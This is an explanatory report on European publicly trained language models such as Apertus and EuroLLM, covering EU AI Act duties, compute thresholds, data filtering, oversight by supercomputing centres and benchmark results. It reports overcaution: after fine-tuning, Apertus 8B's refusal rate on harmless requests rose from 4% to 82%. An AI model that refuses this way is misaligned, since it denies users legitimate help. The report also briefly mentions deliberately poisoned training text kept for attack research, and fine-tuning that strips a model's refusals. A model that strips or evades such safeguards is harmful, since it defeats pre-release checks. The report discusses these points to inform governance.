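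The provider is harder to identify when a consortium develops the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary on a website that tracks the AI Act, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. For EUROPA, the provider is probably Domyn. A centre that only donates computing hours is not a provider, even if its engineers help repair the training software, because it neither develops the model nor puts its name on it.

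Research consortia usually have no legal personality, and their members move on to other work when the grant ends. The provider's duties, however, start with pretraining and last as long as the model is in circulation. Partners would therefore benefit from agreeing before training which of them will keep the documents up to date and respond to the Commission.

The Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A university that publishes weights under a licence allowing commercial use can hardly rely on this exemption, since anyone may put the model into a product.

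A company that adapts an existing model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which rarely happens. For Apertus 70B, that threshold is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest JUPITER award under Regular Access would supply roughly a quarter of it. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

### What an open release removes

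Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- It keeps technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing resources and energy use, and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, on request.
- It gives companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
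- It publishes a summary of the training content.

Non-EU providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers that release their models as open source are exempt from this requirement and the two documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, although it would have met the terms of the Commission's 2024 competition. TildeOpen's licence avoids this problem because it allows commercial use. Providers may require credit and impose proportionate safeguards against dangerous uses, so a ban on malicious use, like the one in BLOOM's licence, is probably acceptable.

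According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider also loses the exemption if it sells separate commercial licences or charges for essential functions or security updates, but it can sell optional support. This matters for Domyn, which promised a free model and earns its money from corporate customers.

The exemption saves a fully open project little work, because its publications already contain most of the required documentation. It saves more work for an open-weight developer that wants to keep its methods private. Both would still need good records if the Commission questioned their compute estimates. Some of those records belong to the computing centre, which may not keep them. Kolev (2026), in *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)*, warns users of Bulgaria's EuroHPC machine that the centre may delete records of individual jobs six months after a project ends.

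### Above 10^25 FLOP

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines that hold it from theft and sabotage. These duties and the basic ones still apply if the model has an open-source licence. On a public machine, the provider would need the computing centre's help with physical security.

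The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A team on a public machine usually knows early whether it will cross the threshold, because it must state its planned computing hours, and often its model size, in its application.

A model's training total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training text, even text the team later discards, but excludes failed experiments, evaluations and synthetic data that others have already published. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The extra training for Apertus 1.5 brought the 70B model's running total to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Training on long texts takes more computation per token than the formula allows for, so the next extension of the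 same model could plausibly cross it.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A public team would often have a good case, since 10^25 FLOP is about a fiftieth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. But the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. A small team may find it simpler to stop training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would reduce the model's quality only slightly.

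### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A university consortium could in principle be fined up to €15 million, although fines must be proportionate.

During the first year, the AI Office offered to work informally with providers that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the duties. Signing helps a provider demonstrate compliance but does not prove it. Models released before 2 August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply. Apertus and TildeOpen came out in September 2025, so the duties applied to them from release. The Act obliges the European Commission to adjust the 10^25 compute threshold as technology changes, but as of the April 2026 version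 of the Commission's published answers, the compute thresholds had not changed since the guidelines appeared.

### How Apertus handled its training data

Two legal duties still apply when a model is released openly, and both concern training data. Apertus is the most fully documented attempt to meet them on a public supercomputer. EU copyright law allows developers to collect publicly accessible text for training unless the rights holder has opted out. Website owners commonly do this in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to keep out.

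Developers normally follow a site's robots.txt file as it stood when the crawler visited. Most site owners who block AI crawlers started only recently, so a dataset built from old crawls contains a lot of text that its owners would now withhold. *Apertus* describes applying the newer refusals to the older text. Its developers took the one million English and one million non-English web domains that contributed the most text and retrieved each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted all its text from crawls dating back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

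That is a modest loss for a model limited more by its training budget than by its data. The method has gaps. The team kept text from sites whose file it could not retrieve, and it did not check smaller sites outside the two lists. Refusals added after January 2025 had no effect, although training did not start until March. An author whose article appears on someone else's website cannot control that site's file.

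The team also removed some personal data and offensive text. A program replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, except in mathematics and code, where it made too many mistakes. It left in names and home addresses, which don't follow such regular patterns. For nine languages, the team trained classifiers to score documents for hate and abuse and dropped the worst 5% in each, but the other 1,800 or so languages had no such filter.

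#### Keeping the model from reciting

A model trained repeatedly on the same passage may learn to reproduce it word for word. This is a copyright problem even if the developer obtained the text lawfully. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by the company's models were unlawful copies.

Apertus used a method called Goldfish loss, which ignores some tokens when it calculates the model's error:

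loss = −(1/K) × Σ gₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here gₜ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and K is the number of tokens not ignored. The method ignored about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or one in 50. The tokens just before a position determine whether the program ignores it, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps, and the model never learns the missing tokens from that passage. To recite 500 tokens, the model would have to guess about ten of them. If it guessed each one correctly half the time, it would recite the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts.

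The developers tested this by planting extracts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training text, repeating each between one and 128 times. They report that the model did not recite the extracts verbatim even after 128 exposures. They ran the test themselves, but they published the extracts, so outsiders can repeat it. The method is weaker for texts that circulate in slightly different versions, because the gaps can fall in different places and one copy can then supply words left out of another. It also does not prevent close paraphrase.

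#### What remains after release

The developers say they designed these filters to comply with the Act's data rules, but this is their own assessment. The legal analysis they cite covers Swiss law, and two lawyers listed among the project's advisers wrote it. The developers' claim is still easier to examine than most because they published the scripts that rebuild the training data. They also disclosed that they had added a small amount of deliberately poisoned text for research on attacks, which users of an ordinary open-weight model could not discover.

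Requests for deletion are harder to satisfy. The *Apertus* model card gives an email address for people who want their personal data or copyrighted work removed. The developers also promised a filter that users can apply to the model's output and should update every six months, but had not yet supplied it. Even when they do, nothing will force users who have already downloaded the weights to install it.

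### The case for checks by the supplier of computing power

Everything described so far depends on developers doing what they say. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that governments can monitor and control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies, and an owner can count them and deny access to them. Governments can therefore use them to see who is building large models, enforce rules, and direct resources towards projects they favour. EuroHPC JU's free allocations already serve this last purpose.

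In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compare companies that rent out computing power to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and refuse certain transactions. A compute provider could similarly protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, check customers' claims, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal covers only customers with enough computing power to build the most advanced models, to spare everyone else the paperwork.

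The weak point is how much a supplier could verify. According to Heim and colleagues, billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough to distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model and to estimate the compute used. The supplier could not tell from them what text the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Checking these would require access to the customer's code and data, or new technology for proving such facts without revealing the rest.

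The proposal's main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal lost its legal basis in the United States.

A public centre often knows more about its users than a cloud company does. It has a written proposal stating the purpose, method and expected result, usually reviewed by outside experts. It can also ask for progress reports, and its engineers may work on the code. If the model is fully open, anyone can examine the training data.

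### What public centres check today

The centres' present rules mostly concern who the user is and whether the work could have a military purpose.

#### Identity and sanctions

LUMI (2026) requires users to register with an organisational email address and makes each project leader responsible for checking members' identities. In a separate document on export restrictions, LUMI (2026) requires users to confirm that they are not on any sanctions list and have no ties to organisations in sanctioned countries. US export rules also apply to the Finnish machine because American suppliers have written them into their contracts with the centre. NAISS (2026), the Swedish supercomputing body, describes the same combination of EU law, national law and suppliers' terms.

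Some centres add technical barriers. CSC, the Finnish centre that operates LUMI, monitors its network to block access from sanctioned countries. TGCC, a French centre, accepts connections only from internet addresses that users declared when they opened their accounts. GWDG's *Export Control* describes a German centre's restrictions on people whose country of origin is under sanctions.

These rules keep out strangers fairly well but are weaker against a project leader who acts in bad faith, because the leader vouches for everyone else.

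#### Civilian use and open weights

Kolev lists weapons and military systems among the prohibited uses of the Bulgarian machine. LRZ, the supercomputing centre near Munich, has users declare that they will not break export rules when they share or publish results (LRZ, 2022).

Such rules are easier to apply to a simulation of airflow around a wing than to an open language model. The Bulgarian policy bars military use of project results without written permission, but a team that publishes weights cannot stop an army from downloading them. LUMI forbids users to transfer computing results to sanctioned countries, while its general terms require research results to be public. EU export law generally exempts information that is already public, which probably resolves the conflict, but LUMI's declaration does not mention the exemption. A team planning to openly release a model trained on LUMI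 would be wise to ask the centre first for written confirmation that this is allowed.

#### Content, ethics and foreign control

Centres rarely look at the content of a project once it is running. In Bulgaria, staff do not routinely inspect datasets, but they may if the law or a well-founded security concern requires it. Users there must manage risks and keep documents if the AI Act applies to their work, but Kolev describes no procedure for checking that they do. The Greek centre GRNET investigates suspicious requests and refers them to the authorities if necessary.

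Ethics receives even less scrutiny. According to IT4Innovations, EuroHPC JU's first AI call aimed to support "ethical" AI, particularly large language models. But EuroHPC JU did not list ethics among its criteria for judging proposals. In practice, ethical oversight depends on the applicant's own university.

Applicants to ordinary access calls must state where they are established, but generally not who owns them. The 2026 competition did require EU control, and Council negotiators added safeguards against risky foreign partners to the plans for AI gigafactories (Council of the EU, 2025). A foreign-owned start-up with an office in the EU could probably still train a model under Fast Lane.

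#### Refusing service

Public centres have considerable power to punish misuse. LUMI can suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. It must report suspected breaches of export rules to Finland's foreign ministry and suspected crimes to the police. The Bulgarian centre can cancel jobs, block access to data and consider past misuse when it reviews later applications. None of the centres' rules described here include a test of the finished model, so a project could follow them all and release a model that nobody outside the team had examined.

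### Objections to a larger role for centres

Little of the world's largest-scale training happens on public machines, and no model known to come from a European public supercomputer has passed 10^25 FLOP. Stricter checks on these machines would not affect the companies whose models cause most concern, but they would affect some of those companies' competitors, such as OVHcloud and Domyn, which now use JUPITER. Smaller models can also be dangerous in particular fields. The revoked American order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. A run of that size takes about 140,000 GPU hours on JUPITER at 200 TFLOP/s per chip, well within an ordinary scientific award.

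Centres also lack the staff and the mandate to check models for safety. Few of their engineers can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the AI Act gives centres no role in supervising general-purpose models. The missing mandate is a real obstacle, but the workload need not be large, because only a handful of very large projects a year would need closer attention. Even if a team ran GH200 chips at their full advertised speed, which no real run achieves, it would need 2.8 million GPU hours to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest Regular Access award on JUPITER is 880,000 hours, so no project under that scheme can cross the threshold, even with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed.

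Splitting a training run across centres could hide its size. A team can pretrain on one machine and continue training on another, and each centre sees only its own share. EuroHPC JU could add up the computing hours, since it makes the awards and receives yearly usage data from the centres. It would not see national allocations or rented chips unless the applicant declared them.

Scientists may reasonably object that closer monitoring will burden ordinary research or expose unpublished ideas. This is a good reason to rely on the usage totals that centres already collect for accounting, and to inspect code and data only in response to a specific concern. Heim and colleagues also warn that strict oversight in one place may push developers elsewhere. Public centres face less of this risk than cloud companies, because users who left would lose free computing time.

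The hardest objection is that neither the centre nor the Commission can retrieve copies of a model once a team has published its weights. An order to withdraw the model only stops further downloads from the official source, whereas a cloud company can shut down its service if it discovers that a customer's model is dangerous. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. Checks before release are therefore more important, and testing only the finished chatbot reveals little about what others could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. A public project could do the same on a smaller scale.

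### Who could check what, and when

Except for the capability tests in the last row, the checks in the next table use information that applicants, centres or EU bodies already have.

| Stage | Check | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Which organisation will be the provider under the AI Act, and who will keep its documents | EuroHPC JU |
| Application | Whether the planned compute, including time on other machines, could pass 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP | Technical reviewers |
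| Application | Where the text comes from and how the team will respect opt-outs | Expert reviewers, with the applicant's legal office |
| During the run | Whether GPU hours and speed match the plan | The centre, with totals from EuroHPC JU |
| During the run | Who can read the unreleased weights | The centre and the project leader |
| Before release | Whether the copyright policy, data summary and licence are ready | EuroHPC JU |
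| Before release | Whether the model has dangerous abilities, including after hostile fine-tuning | Outside specialists, such as a national AI security institute |

Legal duties are easiest to check when a project applies for computing time. A reviewer who already checks the request for GPU hours needs only one more calculation to compare it with the AI Act's thresholds. It is also far better to ask about opt-outs at this stage than afterwards, because removing a website's text from a trained model is nearly impossible without retraining it.

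During the run, the centre can compare its own records with the applicant's forecast. If a project planned 6 × 10^24 FLOP but has used twice the expected hours, the cause may be failures during the run, or the team may be training a larger model than it described. The centre does not have to determine the cause before asking for an explanation and reminding the provider of the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. Passing the figures to the AI Office without the provider's knowledge would need a clearer legal basis than the present terms provide.

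The amount of testing before release could depend on how capable the model is likely to be. Much larger developers have already published the weights of capable models, so a public model that is clearly weaker than those adds little new danger, and a short set of standard tests would be enough. Full testing makes sense for a model that would rival the strongest open models or that specialises in a hazardous subject such as virology.

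The centre cannot simply block publication if a test goes badly. Under LUMI's terms, for example, the centre acquires no rights in its users' work, and users are supposed to publish unless they have agreed otherwise. EuroHPC JU would therefore have to write the condition into the award, with a named evaluator, a deadline for the result and a route of appeal. Without a deadline, the evaluator might take three months, and the team's allocation may end before it can fix any problems the tests reveal.

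## How good the resulting models are

Whether a model was worth the millions of GPU hours granted to train it depends on its purpose. A model can be poor at mathematics but good at translating into Latvian, and it can be valuable to researchers whatever its benchmark scores. The table lists the main models trained largely on public supercomputers since 2024, including two from outside Europe.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Openness | Released |
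|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | fully open | 2024 |
| Fugaku-LLM (Japan) | Fugaku | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | open weights | May 2024 |
| Salamandra 7B | MareNostrum 5 | 7 billion | 12.9 trillion | open weights | October 2024 |
| Teuken | JUWELS Booster | 7 billion | 4 trillion | open weights | November 2024 |
| Minerva 7B | Leonardo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | fully open | November 2024 |
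| EuroLLM 9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | fully open | December 2024 |
| ALIA | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | open weights | 2025 |
| Huginn (US and Germany) | Frontier | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | fully open | February 2025 |
| Apertus | Alps | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | fully open | September 2025 |
| TildeOpen | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | open weights | September 2025 |
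| EuroLLM 22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22 billion | 4 trillion | fully open | December 2025 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Alps | 8 and 70 billion | 19 and 17 trillion | fully open | July 2026 |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo | 9 billion | 10 trillion planned | fully open | partly trained versions, 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM 32B | EuroHPC machines | 32 billion | – | – | training run in 2026 |

By the usual formula, only ALIA and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. It is too early to judge OpenEuroLLM's models. Prelude 9B was still being evaluated in mid-2026, according to its model card, and none of the published checkpoints came from the final phase of training.

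### How benchmark scores mislead

Developers measure a model's ability mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually test their own models and choose which rival models to include, so readers need to know the common ways scores can be misleading.

The best-known problem is contamination, when test questions end up in the training text. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would answer a share a of the others correctly, its score s is

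s = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that scores 60% on a test after memorising a fifth of the questions would get only 50% on new ones. Outsiders found test questions in the published training data of Soofi S. They can't search the training text of Qwen or Gemma, the open-weight models from Alibaba and Google, so contamination may also exaggerate those models' lead.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without leaking any questions, by keeping whichever version scores best. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside six benchmarks that they did not use to choose between versions of Apertus 1.5. During fine-tuning, the 70B model's average score rose by 9 points on the tests that guided development and by 3 points on the six set aside. The 8B model gained about 8 and 3.5 points. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of questions in each group, but gains on the tests that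 guide development probably overstate the general improvement.

The choice of tests can hide large differences between models. The first *Apertus* model card claims performance comparable to models "trained behind closed doors" and reports average scores on six tests of language understanding, with Apertus 70B at 67.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67.3%. But random guessing would average about 39%, and Apertus 8B gets 65.8%, so the tests barely distinguish a small model from one nearly nine times its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scores below a model with 1.7 billion parameters, most likely because the format suits models that have not been trained to chat. The average also excludes mathematics and code, where the first Apertus was weak.

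A model's test score can depend more on how it formats its answers than on its ability. EuroVLM, a European model that reads images, scored 15.8% on a test of diagrams because it answered in sentences when the marking program required a single letter. A more tolerant program gave the same answers 64.3%. K2-V2, a fully open model from Abu Dhabi, scored 88% on a broad exam but 54% on easier school science questions, which suggests a similar fault. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 8B scored 68.8% on HumanEval, a programming test, in one comparison and 85.5% in another. The most likely causes are different prompts or a different way of extracting the code.

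Small tests are also noisy. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 70% could be off by 7 points either way. A lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### General ability

The table gives percentage scores from Xu and colleagues, who tested all the models with any optional reasoning mode switched off. They have an interest in Apertus but tested the other models as outsiders. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of it. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 has competition math problems, and IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions.

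| Test | Apertus 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| MATH-500 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 83.0 |

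Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor but worse than Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size that Meta released 19 months earlier, in December 2024. Llama does better on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. The gap is more likely to come from Meta's earlier experience, its experiments, its choice of data and its much larger fine-tuning effort than from a shortage of GPU hours in the final run. Both models' main pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens, and Meta reported 7 million H100 hours for a model of this size, against 6 million GH200 hours for Apertus.

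EuroLLM 22B supports the same conclusion. Training it took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used for the first Apertus 70B, and it equals or beats that model on four of the six tests in the table. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), its developers' own report, claims results competitive with models of comparable size. That may have been true of the models available while EuroLLM was being developed, but the newer Qwen3.5 27B scores 20 points higher on MMLU and 45 points higher on HumanEval.

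OLMo 3.1 32B is also fully open and has fewer than half the parameters of Apertus 1.5 70B, yet it is well ahead in mathematics and programming, so full openness does not explain the gap either. Reasoning mode helps Apertus less than it helps some rivals. It raises Apertus 1.5 8B from 51% to 71% on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME 2025 competition problems the model scores 24% with reasoning, against 69% for OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model of similar size.

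Among smaller models, the lag is about two years. Apertus 1.5 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, on 14 of 19 tests, but beats Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 9B on only four. Three of those four tests measure how well a model follows instructions, which the Apertus team had made a priority.

#### Reliability

For a public office, reliability may matter more than exam scores. Xu and colleagues asked the models short factual questions about real people and things. Apertus 1.5 70B answered 23% correctly, gave a false answer to 60% and declined the rest. The first version gave fewer false answers (54%). The new model is much better at recognising and declining questions about things that do not exist, but it is also more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. On a test of such requests, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 82% during fine-tuning. Some of those prompts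 do deserve a refusal, but a change that large would annoy ordinary users.

#### The leading models

Xu and colleagues' main comparisons leave out the strongest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and all the leading closed models. Published scores allow a rough comparison with the closed models. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The first Apertus 70B matched GPT-3.5's score in 2025, and Apertus 1.5 is still about ten points behind GPT-4. On GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, Apertus 1.5 70B scores 32%. In November 2025 Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro on the test's hardest questions, with reasoning switched on.

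An outside test by the Zurich agency Liip found a smaller gap in a narrower task. In August 2026 Liip tested Apertus 1.5 against the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* cautions against comparing the two directly. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads the agency's generative AI projects, told Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the new version gives more useful answers than the old one and declines more often when it lacks information. It still falls short on faithfulness, Liip's most important criterion, which measures how much of an answer the source documents support. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

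### Smaller European languages

Translation gives public models their best results. Xu and colleagues compared translations of news texts with reference translations by people, using a score called chrF:

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

P is the share of short character sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that the model reproduced. The table gives scores for translation from English on a scale from 0 to 100. Ministral 3 8B is a small model from Mistral, and Gemma 4 31B is one of Google's newer open-weight models.

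| Into | EuroLLM 22B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 60.9 | 55.8 | 45.1 | 49.3 |
| Latvian | 59.0 | 54.8 | 44.9 | 54.5 |
| Lithuanian | 56.1 | 52.0 | 44.5 | 52.8 |
| Slovenian | 60.1 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Slovak | 56.5 | 54.2 | 47.6 | 55.9 |
| Hungarian | 53.3 | 51.9 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Finnish | 65.2 | 61.8 | 56.8 | 66.1 |

EuroLLM 22B, trained in Barcelona on 4 trillion tokens, beats a larger and newer Google model in six of the seven languages. Its lead in the Baltic languages is wide enough that it is probably real. Apertus 1.5 8B roughly matches the Google model in Latvian with about a quarter of the parameters. Only about a fifth of Prelude 9B's training text is in languages other than English, some 2 trillion tokens spread over 35 languages, so its results will help show how much text a smaller language needs.

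An accurate translation can get a low chrF score because of its spelling or alphabet. The first Apertus 8B scored 54.9 for English to Serbian in Cyrillic script, and version 1.5 scored 8.2. The newer model probably wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which is also standard, so almost no characters matched. If so, the low score is a problem for users who asked for Cyrillic, but it doesn't show that the model got worse at Serbian.

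Project members and their professional contacts who speak both languages also rated translations. They didn't know which model had produced each one, which limits the bias. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77%, up from 52% for the first version, while EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5% and Ministral 3 8B scored zero. Romansh has only about 60,000 speakers, so companies have little reason to train for it. The result for Swiss German was much weaker, at 34% for the Bernese dialect and 28% for the St. Gallen dialect.

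Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 8B scored 1.32% on a very hard translation test, matching GPT-OSS-20B and outperforming Google Translate. That score means 12 of its 911 translations passed. Seven passed for the first Apertus 8B and six for the larger Apertus 1.5. These counts are far too small to rank the models.

The peer-reviewed version of *Apertus* (ACL, 2026) says that the models rival or surpass open-weight ones on multilingual benchmarks. This holds for tests in which a model chooses the most natural continuation of a text. The first Apertus 8B averages 50% on six such tests, and the later Qwen3.5 9B averages 48%. But on Global-MMLU, which tests subject knowledge with exam questions in many languages, the finished Apertus 1.5 8B gets 59% and Qwen3.5 9B gets 75%.

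Xu and colleagues write that their 13-point deficit to Alibaba's Qwen on English knowledge shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests. The median gap across the 12 tests is 2.75 points, but the average is 6, and the gap on Global-MMLU is 15, slightly more than in English. Qwen apparently applies what it learned in English and Chinese to other languages, so a government office that needs correct answers in Slovak may do better with Qwen than with a model trained on more Slovak text.

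Locally written tests are harder for models than translated ones. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, EuroLLM 9B averaged 41% on a test of Polish language and culture and ranked 136th. It scored highest on history (49%) and lowest on vocabulary (34%). Its developers list Polish as a supported language, so a model's list of supported languages is evidently a poor guide to how well it knows a country.

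Comparisons of the other models are less complete. The only tests of European languages in the *Apertus* model card leave out Finnish, Poro's main language, so Poro's low average of 61.7% there does not measure its performance in that language. In its makers' own tests, Poro clearly beat earlier open models in Finnish. Teuken's developers reported competitive results on standard tests translated into the EU's languages. Tilde evaluates TildeOpen with Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with four options per question, available in 122 language variants. Such tests are useful for comparing languages, but a fair ranking would require an independent evaluator to run all the models through them with the same prompts.

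Apertus 1.5 8B had the lowest word error rate of four models compared on Polish speech recognition, but at 44% it was still too inaccurate to be usable. The other three, general audio models from 2024 and 2025, had error rates of 65% to 99%. Nobody has evaluated Apertus in most of the roughly 1,800 languages in its training text.

### Value to researchers

A fully open model can be worth having even if it scores badly, because researchers can trace its behaviour back to its training. For example, Xu and colleagues report that a method for detecting made-up answers from a model's internal signals worked on Llama but failed on Apertus 8B. The developers traced the failure to signals that grew roughly a hundredfold towards the model's later layers. The method worked after they corrected for this, and the finding led them to reconsider part of their training recipe.

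Intermediate checkpoints let researchers study when an ability or a fault appears. A dataset on Hugging Face contains test results from March 2026 for successive checkpoints of Apertus 8B, including one trained on only 210 billion tokens, less than 2% of the full training text. The tests were run on Leonardo, a different publicly funded machine from the one used to train the model.

In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin rated the model's public summary of its training data. The summary as a whole scored 87 out of 100 for transparency, 84 for usefulness and 70 for correctness, but its section of general information scored only 48 for clarity. The lab could not have checked as much of the documentation for an ordinary open-weight model.

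Even an open model can have faults that its developers can't fully explain. Apertus 1.5 sometimes responds that another company made it, mostly in languages with little online text. The first version did not do this. The developers searched their fine-tuning data and found nothing that conveyed another company's identity. They suspect that text written by other AI models caused the problem, but they can't yet show this.

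For research, the main rival to Apertus and EuroLLM is OLMo, which is stronger in English, mathematics and code, so a researcher who studies reasoning in English has little reason to prefer Apertus. Apertus and EuroLLM are more useful for studying how models learn many languages, and Apertus is also more useful for studying the effect of respecting website opt-outs. There is still little evidence that outsiders use them this way. Much of the published follow-on work comes from the Swiss developers' own universities. One example is MeditronFO, EPFL's open framework for medical models, which is partly based on Apertus.

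### Who uses the models

Apertus has the most evidence of use. Its developers' community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo in 2026 that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative models, and Hugging Face had counted over four million downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same files every day. The total also doesn't show which versions people want. The original 70-billion-parameter base model, the version before fine-tuning, had 528 downloads in a month in mid-2026, according to its page.

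The organisations that use Apertus provide some evidence of its quality. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents on the canton's own systems, and its migration office benefits most. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). AI Singapore adapted it, alongside other models, for Southeast Asian languages in its SEA-LION project. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said they chose Apertus because its data and training are documented.

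Artificialy, a Ticino firm that builds AI systems, often prefers Apertus for translating among Switzerland's national languages. The firm rates Apertus below other open-weight models at tasks that require a series of actions, such as comparing and booking flights. Most of these uses involve translation or sensitive documents and few involve mathematics or programming, which matches the test results fairly well.

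Public AI, the model's official international host, announced at launch that it had set aside over 115,000 GPU hours to run the model in September 2025, equal to about 160 chips running all month. Its announcement, *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), compared this capacity with the monthly consumer computing of a city the size of Geneva. The figure doesn't measure how much of that capacity people used.

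The models have few known deployments for the money spent. At JUPITER's estimated cost of €1.10 per GPU hour, the 15 million GPU hours for the first main run and the version 1.5 project cost about €16.5 million, or €235,000 for each of the 70 known deployments. The compute cost per user is lower than this, because anyone can run an open model without telling its makers, but the €16.5 million excludes salaries and most of the experiments for the first version.

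There is much less visible evidence that people use the smaller European models. Some of their makers aimed mainly to train researchers or to provide a model for one country's language, so a low profile abroad does not show that they failed.

### The dispute over their worth

Critics say the models are late, small and little used. Weeks after the first Apertus launched, some users called it "unusable" and said it could not answer basic questions. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, whose firm uses the model, estimated that it launched about two years behind the best American ones. Judging by MMLU scores, the gap was closer to three years. The Swiss project also takes a significant share of the country's public computing, and Lavrovsky acknowledged that this allocation is debated. In March 2026 OpenEuroLLM said it would need more computing than its large EuroHPC award provides.

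Defenders of these models largely accept their scores but dispute that the goal is to match frontier models. Imanol Schlag, one of the Apertus project's leaders, said that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about giving organisations something they can build on. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* argues that dependence on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta carries risks, including uncertain availability.

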